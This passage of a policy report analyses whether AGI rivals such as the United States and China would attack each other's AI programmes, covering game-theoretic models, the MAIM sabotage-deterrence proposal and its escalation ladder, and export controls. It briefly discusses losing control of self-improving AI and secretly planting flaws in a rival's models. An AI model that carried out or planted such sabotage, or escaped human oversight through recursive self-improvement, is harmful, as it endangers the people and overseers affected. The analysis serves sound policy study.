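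The result depends on how much a country gains by accelerating while its rival is cautious. Suppose acceleration raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and being first is worth 10 and being second 2. The expected gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the shared cost is below 1.6, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If the shared cost is above 1.6, mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country gains nothing by being cautious alone.

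Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Caution is then easier to maintain if AGI is likely to be many rounds away and moving cautiously brings high payoffs in the meantime. The model shows why both countries might hurry. But they start with equal chances and payoffs, so neither is the leader or the laggard, and the model cannot show which would strike.

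RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* adds the option to deceive but still leaves out the option to attack. States that have agreed to restraint can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Inspection helps deter cheating because the other side can punish it, but less time remains for punishment as AGI gets closer. The only penalties that might still work are those that affect a state's position after AGI arrives. In Fearon's model, too, restraint fails because nothing can enforce a bargain after power shifts.

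*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an academic model in which "preemption" means deploying AGI before the rival does, not attacking the rival. It assumes that the second mover is completely dominated and ends up with almost nothing. It finds that the risk of even an enormous disaster would not discourage a player from deploying, because a player that waited would suffer the same disaster if the rival's AI went wrong. Nuclear war is different because a state can hope to avoid it by not attacking. The danger of catastrophe could therefore prevent a first strike even if it did not slow the race.

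*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, does include hostile acts. It models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or powerful new weapons made possible by AGI makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play has this effect even though it can help players cooperate in many games, including the one that Abraham and colleagues studied. Root finds that accumulating shared dangers, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, could eventually create conditions for cooperation.

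In Root's basic result, each country does better by sabotaging the other regardless of what the other does, so the result gives no reason to single out either one. In Fearon's model, which accounts for unequal strength, the leader has the lower threshold for striking when both face the same fall in power, but the laggard may expect a much larger fall. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a wargame RAND developed to study when rivals would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down.

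## Why would the side that is behind attack?

For war to be worthwhile in Fearon's model, a laggard must expect a larger loss of power than a leader must. But if the leader is about to build superintelligence, the laggard may expect to lose nearly everything. Several strategists have concluded that a state in that position would sabotage its rival. Some want the state to announce this in advance, hoping the leader will hold back.

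### Two ways for the laggard to lose

The side that is behind might attack because it fears that the leader will build superintelligence and keep control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could keep inventing weapons faster than anyone else could respond. They think this pace would matter more than any single weapon. In their example, an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not satisfy Russia.

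A government that had won such a position might still leave its rivals alone. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that even if the United States could defeat China, it might suffer serious harm in doing so. A confrontation could reduce its trade and divert resources from an economic boom, and a few surviving Chinese warheads might reach American cities. But he adds that Washington might want to weaken China anyway, before it caught up and became a threat again. Beijing could not know in advance which Washington would choose.

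The leader might also build superintelligence and lose control of it, which would endanger the laggard along with everyone else, including the leader's allies. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is more likely when AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, a process they call an intelligence recursion. Even a laggard that trusted the leader's intentions would therefore have a reason to stop the leader. A binding treaty, the missing remedy in Fearon's account, would not help, because a government cannot make promises on behalf of a system it does not control.

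The risk that the leader loses control of its AI adds little to the laggard's case for war. In the earlier numerical example, fear of domination gave the laggard a reason for war only if it thought domination was more than about 78% likely. Suppose the leader has a 10% chance of losing control, which the laggard considers as bad as domination. The laggard would still have to think that a leader that kept control was more than about 76% likely to dominate it. And if the laggard crippled the leader and then built superintelligence itself, it would also risk losing control.

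The laggard also has limited time to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats this almost as a matter of definition. If a rival could still deter the leader after the leader had superintelligence, the leader would not have gained a decisive military advantage. An attack meant to prevent that advantage therefore has to come before the system is finished.

The laggard also cannot count on fear of losing control to stop the leader. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, it goes ahead.

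Until then, the laggard can copy the leader's methods or steal its models. Delaney thinks a laggard that expects to keep up this way will see no need for sabotage, although China, which has less computing power, might fall behind even with identical models. A sudden jump in AI progress could take the laggard by surprise, and slow progress might never give anyone a decisive lead. By his reasoning, an attack is most plausible if the leader pulls away over months or years.

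The states furthest behind may have the strongest motive to attack. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They ask what else must be true if the case for racing is right, without taking a position on whether superintelligence would be decisive.

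The case for the United States racing to build superintelligence assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, since otherwise the United States could safely come second. It also assumes that governments are rational, care above all about survival and understand what superintelligence could do, since otherwise no rival would be racing. A rival that fits this description must see an American project as a threat to its existence, so it has good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project is complete.

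An attack on a nuclear power could bring ruinous retaliation, but Katzke and Futerman argue that retaliation would be uncertain because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear war. The laggard might expect a limited attack, by hackers or with conventional weapons, to lead only to a limited war. If it thought such an attack would erase the leader's advantage, it might prefer the risk of war to permanent insecurity.

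They consider three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find none convincing. Its rivals might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might hide its project, but one that large would leave traces in energy use, supply chains and the activity of researchers. China might leave the United States alone if it thought its own chance of winning was good enough, but the race would then have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

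Tight security does not solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal the results. If it can steal them, racing gains the United States little. Security measures that gather the work in a few guarded places also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

The argument is strong against anyone who is certain of both assumptions, but weaker against a government that only thinks they may be true. If a laggard put the chance that superintelligence is decisive at 30%, for example, that could justify spending heavily on AI but be far too low to justify attacking a nuclear power, because a wasted investment does much less harm than a lost war.

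Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would do better to hold back, and they describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival holds back does best to hold back too. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This threshold is low because victory is worth only 2, given the dangers of war, loss of control and the collapse of democracy at home. A government that valued victory at more than 10 would face a prisoner's dilemma.

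### How MAIM would work

Katzke and Futerman see an attack by the laggard as a danger to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM a few months later, want to use the threat of such an attack as a deterrent. If every state that might seek dominance through AI expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt, perhaps none will try.

The proposal depends on sabotage being easier than defence, and Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think it is. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, so well-resourced states can obtain their secrets. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A leader could fix these weaknesses only slowly, and doing so would set it back in the race.

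The laggard would start with mild measures and move to harsher ones if the leader carried on. Delaney, drawing partly on the original proposal, ranks the options by severity. Cyberattacks on training runs are the mildest, followed by covert physical sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections. Frequent assassinations of leading researchers are next, then missile strikes on data centres, then nuclear weapons. One nuclear option is to detonate warheads high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would wreck electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks China is far less likely to use the more severe measures.

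China may lack an option in the middle of this ladder. According to Delaney, China apparently has no way to hit the continental United States with long-range missiles that Americans would know were not nuclear. Beijing might therefore have to choose between covert damage and an attack that Washington could mistake for the start of a nuclear war. The United States has stealth bombers that can carry conventional bombs across the Pacific, so an American laggard would have an option that a Chinese one may lack.

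Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. It is plausible that each can damage the other's programme and may soon have reason to, but doubtful that the fear of sabotage is already holding anyone back. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, which MAIM should deter. They also describe the default as "unstructured preemption", which governments would still have to turn into something more stable.

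To make MAIM stable, its proponents want governments to set out an escalation ladder, link sabotage to specific national interests and keep discussing where the limits lie. Governments would also let others verify what AI projects are doing, and avoid fortifying them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists two further steps for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race. Companies would build data centres far from important military and civilian sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and they would forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. Forgoing it would be a large concession by the leader, because defences that let saboteurs in may let thieves in as well.

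### Would the threat be enough?

MAIM could mean that laggards will attack or that they will not need to. Delaney separates the prediction that rivals will stop a unilateral bid for superintelligence from the recommendation that they should. He then breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead:

| Step | His estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
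| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplied together, Delaney's estimates give a chance of about 25%. The first two steps alone give 42%, which implies a substantial chance of Chinese attacks that do real damage. His figures also imply a chance of about 17% that such attacks happen and the United States refuses to back down. But he recognises that the steps affect one another. If Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, it might do better not to race, at least visibly, and China would then have nothing to attack. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and he considers only China as the attacker.

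Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to work, but they do not rely on it alone. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which included military strikes. They explain that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a rival would disrupt a project before it became dangerous. They call this preemption, but by this report's definitions it is prevention. They also doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it foresaw such a response. In their view, laggards would mostly attack leaders that had ignored or misread the threat.

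Critics doubt that the threat would deter even a leader that understood it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, who argued that a state loses about as much by stopping a programme as by having a rival destroy it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, similarly thought that a dedicated rival would not lose enough in an attack to be deterred.

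A simple calculation shows that this objection is serious. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to the leader, giving up AI is worth 0, and successful sabotage leaves the leader at −1 because it also loses its data centres. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing has an expected value of 10 − 11*s*, so the leader stops only if sabotage is more than about 91% likely to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals should aim their threats at the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, to push the leader towards safer ones. In the example, a leader that could keep ordinary AI, worth 6, would settle for it if sabotage had more than about a 36% chance of success. The threat is much more effective when the leader can keep something valuable by complying. The leader would also want to know that the laggard was not racing ahead in the meantime. Delaney expects China to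 accept limits on its own AI in return, because a government frightened enough to attack over superintelligence should be willing to stop building it.

If the leader keeps racing anyway, Hendrycks and Khoja still see some benefit. The leader would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. Rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". By that point deterrence would have failed, and the laggard would be considering a harsher attack.

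### Could sabotage set the leader back for long?

Peter Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage for sabotage to prevent, given that they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the feedback loop in AI research could make even a small lead decisive. The evidence for that feedback loop is still thin.

A leader could put its data centres underground or distribute a training run across many sites. Delaney lists both as ways for American AI to survive an attack, but argues that computing power is currently concentrated in a few places that are easy to hit, and that protecting it would take so much time and money that China might catch up anyway. These defences would therefore protect the leader better in a few years than they do today. A laggard that expected this would have a reason to strike early, while the targets were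 still exposed.

The leader might also recover quickly. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays the leader by at least six months. On most estimates of the American lead, such a delay could bring China roughly level. Staying level would take repeated attacks against improving defences. Delaney credits only one measure on his list, an electromagnetic pulse, with a delay of years, and that would itself be a nuclear attack.

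The laggard might gain more by secretly planting flaws in the leader's models, or by claiming to have done so, than by attacking buildings. Delaney suggests that the United States might then stop trusting its own models with sensitive tasks. It would need those models for military work to gain a decisive advantage, and its doubt about them could last longer than any physical damage.

### Which step would trigger an attack?

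A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Delaney describes how a leader could exploit this by adding computing power and enlarging training runs in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation without human researchers. They think sabotage would clearly be justified at that point. Delaney considers even this line fuzzy, because automation can increase by degrees.

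Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is not very close, though, because a company might drift into fully automated research without any official deciding to cross a line, and no government disables a power grid gradually.

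Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier limits with wider safety margins. But earlier limits would require the laggard to threaten projects that looked less dangerous, often on weaker evidence. Rehman and his colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence, which would exist even without MAIM. The seriousness of the danger depends on how well the laggard can observe the leader's work.

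### Would the leader take the threat seriously?

The leader may think the laggard is bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, he argues that small attacks can show the laggard is serious when words do not.

This answer conflicts with another of Hendrycks and Khoja's replies. Wildeford and Delaney objected that a victim might be unable to identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this does not matter, because the risk of sabotage deters a leader no matter who carries it out. But a leader that does not know who sabotaged it cannot tell whose limits it has crossed or with whom to negotiate. If it mistakes a corrupted training run for an ordinary fault, it receives no warning. A laggard that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to give up some secrecy, and with it some protection from retaliation.

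Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology, and need little excuse to do it. This argument is convincing for espionage and cyberattacks, which are routine, but less so for missile strikes, which a political leader would have to order and defend.

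Even a credible threat might not make the leader yield. Delaney warns that hawks could portray any concession as weakness. However, he expects American voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and thinks this would favour a settlement.

Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the bid for total dominance, which a state could consider an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view eventually, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the leader can also claim self-defence if it believes it must build superintelligence before its rival does.

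### If the United States falls behind

American strategists have begun to consider what their own country should do if it is the laggard. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses this case in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He assumes, but does not predict, that AGI is imminent or already exists. He considers what each government would face while both are pursuing AGI, when one is on the verge of it, when only one has it, and when both do.

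Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation because, according to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, states already accept them to some extent as normal conduct short of war. He calls missile and bomb attacks the "final option" and the most dangerous one, and says bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. Dir.bg adds that he does not work out how China would probably respond.

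Stokes's recommendations are more cautious than some coverage suggested. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, for example, presented them as a call for war. He wants Washington to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine such scenarios, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. If Washington still needs such an exercise, it may not have decided when it would sabotage a rival, which is further reason to doubt that a working deterrence regime already exists.

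Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This fits his view that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. According to CNAS's summary of the study, a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and might be unable to do so. On this view, a laggard would have time to steal or copy the technology after the leader had succeeded. The argument for MAIM assumes that the leader's success may leave the laggard no time, which would make an attack most urgent. Stokes discusses military attack but doubts that assumption.

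The Chinese press responded angrily. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an opinion article in the Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party's press group, said that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It also stressed CNAS's links to the American government and suggested that such ideas could become official policy. The portal China.com used the words "utterly reckless" in the headline of its report, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026).

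These articles are not statements of government policy, and Global Times did not discuss what China would do if it were the laggard. Its objection to attacking civilian infrastructure would also apply to a Chinese strike on American data centres. TechRadar asked whether the American reasoning would justify China in bombing American data centres for self-preservation. The reaction is modest evidence against the hope that governments will come to see sabotage as legitimate self-defence. If a think-tank study drew this response, Beijing might well take an official threat as preparation for war.

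China's willingness to attack if it were behind would depend on how seriously its leaders take superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares this scepticism has less reason to fear falling behind. If these accounts are right, the United States would currently be more likely than China to attack if it were behind, because more of its strategists and companies take superintelligence seriously. Most estimates, however, still put the United States in the lead.

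## Why would the side that is ahead attack?

A leader that expects to lose its lead has a reason to attack early, because a later attack would be less likely to succeed. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher and co-author of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks a preventive attack could appeal to a state that had already developed AGI and was determined to keep its advantage.

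### Why a leader might expect to be caught

Leaders mostly fear being copied. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily get into American laboratories. He also thought the secrets behind a leading model, such as its design and the rules for scaling it up, could be explained in an hour-long phone call. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

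Aschenbrenner also described how theft could put the laggard ahead. If the laggard stole an automated AI researcher and used it with fewer precautions than the leader, it could go through the feedback loop faster and reach superintelligence first. But it would need enough computing power to run many copies of the stolen system, and China is short of advanced chips.

A leader that expects to be caught gains much more from its lead if it can make the lead permanent. In Fearon's model, with the yearly prize set at 1, an extra fifth of the prize is worth 0.2 if held for one year and 2 if held permanently. If war would bring losses of 1, the leader has no reason to fight for the one-year gain, but it might fight for the permanent one.

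Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union at the time, so the side that was ahead took the risk. However, it chose a naval blockade over an air strike and then negotiated a settlement. The crisis is better evidence that a leader will risk a war than that it will start one.

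### Four ways to make a lead last

A leader could disable the laggard's AI projects, coerce the laggard into stopping them, disarm it, or outgrow it without using force.

The most direct method is to disable the rival's projects. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people behind them, from researchers to investors. The same amount of damage benefits a leader more than a laggard. If each side can delay the other by six months, a laggard that is six months behind only catches up, while a leader that is six months ahead doubles its lead. But the leader cannot erase what its rival has already learned. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to copy, so an attacker would have to concentrate on the chips, electricity and people needed to build the next ones.

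Coercion would force the laggard to give up its most advanced work but leave its data centres standing. The leader would have to check that the laggard had complied and convince it that no further demands would follow. A nuclear-armed laggard could also refuse. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that such a state can answer threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. He accepts that AGI may provide new ways to harm another country's people, but the nuclear powers can already destroy each other's populations.

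Disarming the laggard would remove that obstacle. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably do this. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. Fearon doubts that a leader could ever be confident enough to try. It could not test the plan in realistic conditions, and the laggard could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably or smuggle bombs into the leader's ports. The leader would need near-perfect success, because destroying 99% of an arsenal of 500 warheads would still leave five.

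The leader could also outgrow its rival. Aschenbrenner considers annual economic growth of tens of percent plausible once AI can automate most work. If two economies started out equal and one grew by 20% a year while the other grew by 4%, the first would be more than four times as large after ten years. This weakens the case for attack considerably, because the leader can expect to become richer and safer, and to get most of what it wants, without a war. Starting one could wreck the boom.

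But outgrowing a rival does not give the leader control over it. Fearon points out that even an excellent defence industry would not let a state take over North Korea or coerce it very effectively. A leader that wanted security and wealth could accept that limit unless it also wanted to dictate its rival's policies. The growth would also have to happen mostly in the leader's economy. If the laggard could copy the AI behind it, both economies would grow faster and the gap might never open.

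These methods also differ in how long they take. Mueller assumes that a country will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it fully into its economy and armed forces. Fearon also expects delays between an AI's ideas and working weapons, because engineers still have to build and test them. A leader that expects its rival to catch up within months therefore probably can't build the means to disarm it in time. A leader with a long enough lead to build them has less reason to fear its rival catching up. A leader in a hurry would mostly be limited to weapons it already has, of which cyber sabotage is the least dangerous.

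### Proposals for using a lead

Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. The United States had not done so during its nuclear monopoly after 1945. He gave several reasons why human leaders might hold back. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and governments are similarly cautious with their territory. Leaders may also have moral objections to conquest, doubt that it would work or fail to persuade their own officials.

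Bostrom thought that these restraints might affect an AI much less than a human government. Partly for this reason, he expected a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage to form a singleton, which it could do by negotiation or by force. His argument concerns a frontrunner that already has a decisive advantage. It gives much less reason to expect an attack from a state that is six months ahead and unsure how much advantage its lead gives it.

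Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its democratic allies to reach superintelligence well ahead of China. He illustrates the power of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in about 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

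Aschenbrenner does not propose to use this advantage for an attack. He prefers a lead of about two years to one of two months, partly because the allies would then have time to pause for safety research. In his plan, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He hopes that the offer would prevent a last-ditch Chinese attempt at sabotage.

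The plan's weakness is its timing. Aschenbrenner rejects an early arms control treaty because either side could break it and race ahead, but by the time of his later deal, nobody could stop the United States from breaking its promises. This is the commitment problem from Fearon's article, and it gives China a reason to act before the offer arrives. The deal might also require force. Aschenbrenner models it on the agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which he says ultimately rests on American military power. If China rejected the limits and built superintelligence anyway, the United States would have to accept that or attack.

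Public statements from governments and companies are less specific. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump, who declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026 and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. They also quote Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of actions that would "slow geopolitical rivals". Neither called for an attack, and export controls would also slow a rival. But Chinese officials could read such remarks as evidence that the United States intends to keep its lead permanently. Mueller advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to oversell what AGI could do for its military power. He adds that the American government has little say in this compared with companies, which promote the technology to attract investment.

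### RAND's classification of responses

RAND has also classified the ways states might respond to the prospect of AGI. Its summary, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, appears to describe Mueller's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The classification covers states that see a rival about to win the race and states that have already developed AGI and must deal with challenges to their new dominance. It concentrates on preventive actions against rival AI programmes, and the paper uses the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to identify what might lead governments to take them.

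RAND therefore treats the period after AGI arrives as dangerous too. A state that had won the race might still attack to keep others from catching up. According to the summary, not knowing what AGI can do might make preventive action seem urgent, but leaders may also avoid great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. A state that already has AGI could test its own system, so it would be less uncertain about what AGI can do, but it would still have to guess how soon its rival would match it.

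Mueller's paper also lists four capabilities that enthusiasts say AGI could bring: irresistible military and cyber power, near-perfect defences, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. The last would give the leader another way to lock in its lead, since it would not need to defeat its rival's army if it could change what the rival's citizens and officials believed. Fearon considers mind control on that scale fanciful and expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and distrustful instead.

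Mueller also expects an attacker's choice of method to depend on how extreme the method is and how easily the victim could trace it. Small or hidden attacks may look safer and cheaper. A leader is therefore more likely to begin with sabotage it can deny than with missiles, although it would still risk exposure and escalation.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on a similar choice, in which participants debated how American security might suffer if China reached AGI before any American firm. The more they thought an early lead would matter, the more seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage would last. The exercise is evidence about how advisers reason, not about what a president would order.

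### Slowing the rival without attacking

The leader can also try to preserve its lead through export controls, which do not count as a strike. If they work, the leader has less reason to expect the laggard to catch up, and so less reason to attack.

Their effect on China's progress is disputed. Chinese firms have reportedly delayed releases for lack of computing power, but Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that more expensive chips would not keep China out of the race. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for at most about 60% of the cost of a data centre. Chip manufacturing is therefore less than 12% of the total, so tripling its cost would raise the total by less than 24%. But this calculation covers only price, and Aschenbrenner admitted that nobody knew how many advanced chips China could produce.

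Chip controls that work may give the laggard more reason to fight. They widen the gap it already fears, so a policy that reassures the leader can make the laggard the declining side. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* attributes a calming effect to ordinary trade barriers, but chip controls may not have that effect because they also aim to change how power shifts.

Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is the usual warning. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japanese leaders chose to fight while they still had fuel. Mueller cites this as a case of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race. The comparison suggests that export controls are most dangerous when they create a deadline. Controls on chips create a weaker deadline than an oil embargo, because data centres do not use up chips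 the way navies use up fuel, and China can make some chips itself.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China has not attacked in response. This shows that a state can tolerate such controls for years, but it is weak evidence about the future because neither side has yet been on the verge of superintelligence.

Chip controls may also affect the risk of war over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. As long as Chinese firms can buy chips made there, a war that stopped the factories would hurt China's AI industry as well as America's. Controls reduce China's potential loss and so weaken one of its reasons to avoid war.

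### When the leader should wait

Copeland's reasoning about rising states implies that a leader should wait if it is confident of widening its lead, but not if it expects the laggard to catch up. Most governments would be somewhere in between, and the earlier numbers show how confident they would need to be to justify waiting.

If the prize is worth 1 a year and future payoffs are discounted by 10% a year, the whole prize is worth 10 today. A leader with a 0.7 chance of winning it in a war that costs 1 can expect 6 from attacking now. If the leader waits, it keeps 0.7 of this year's prize, and next year its chance of winning will be 0.9 if the lead has widened or 0.5 if the laggard has caught up. If it can then claim what a war would be worth to it, it gets 8 or 4, which makes waiting worth 7.9 today if the lead widens and 4.3 if it disappears. The leader should therefore wait if it thinks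 the chance of a wider lead is more than about 47%. If the war cost 3 instead of 1, about 42% would be enough.

In this example, a leader will prefer peace as long as it thinks pulling away is about as likely as being caught. Even certainty of being caught might not justify war if the laggard shared the gains from peace, as in Powell's version of the model. There, the leader's threshold for war was a fall of about 0.24, and being caught would be a fall of only 0.2.

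The United States also has some reason to doubt that it will be caught soon. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although Aschenbrenner expected it to make an all-out effort once its leaders understood the stakes. Mueller describes another possibility, in which China lets the Americans develop AGI first, copies it and then puts it to better use. The United States would then fall behind in manufacturing and military power rather than in research. Sabotaging Chinese training runs would do little to prevent that, so a leader facing this kind of decline would have a motive to attack but no obvious target.

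### When the leader fears sabotage

The advice to wait assumes that the laggard will not attack in the meantime, but proponents of MAIM expect it to sabotage the leader. A leader that believes this must expect more danger as its lead grows, which gives it a pre-emptive motive even though its position is not declining.

In the same example, if the lead is certain to widen unless saboteurs intervene, and successful sabotage would leave the two sides level, the leader does better by attacking once it thinks sabotage is more than about 53% likely to succeed. This assumes that the attack would remove the threat of sabotage, which may be the hardest part. Bombing could not reliably destroy a rival's hacking teams, which can work from almost anywhere. Missiles are easier to find, but China's long-range missiles carry nuclear warheads, and attacking them could start the war that the leader most wants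 to avoid.

Mueller includes attacks of this kind in a strategy he calls "protect and preempt", in which a state destroys its rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, or even before it can develop them. An attack at that earlier stage would be preventive by the usual definitions. He notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not. The leader would therefore want to describe its attack as pre-emptive, whatever its motive. Mueller also warns that if the rival can trace the attack, it may become convinced that a larger war is coming.

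The leader might also be wrong about the laggard's plans. If China intended to copy American AGI, it would have little reason to sabotage it, and an American attack would start the conflict it was meant to prevent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a less dangerous response, in which the United States makes its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and develops ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A leader that could recover from sabotage would not have to guess whether its rival was about to attempt it.

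## How does the visibility of AI progress change who moves?

A government has only partial evidence of how wide the gap between leader and laggard is and whether it is growing or shrinking, so it may act on a mistaken estimate. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the pace of progress towards AGI matter more for stability than the actual pace.

### What a rival can and cannot see

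The physical side of AI is the easiest to observe. Large data centres require visible construction and a great deal of electricity, and a few firms make nearly all of the most advanced chips. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that companies and governments already make informed estimates of how much computing power others have. They can also test any model that a rival releases.

Computing power is an imperfect guide. Brundage points out that a country may run a data centre on another country's territory, which hides who controls the chips. He also doubts that external signs alone can reveal whether chips are doing civilian or military work. A developer with better algorithms gets more out of each chip. An analyst looking only at computing power would not have guessed that Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 scored almost the same.

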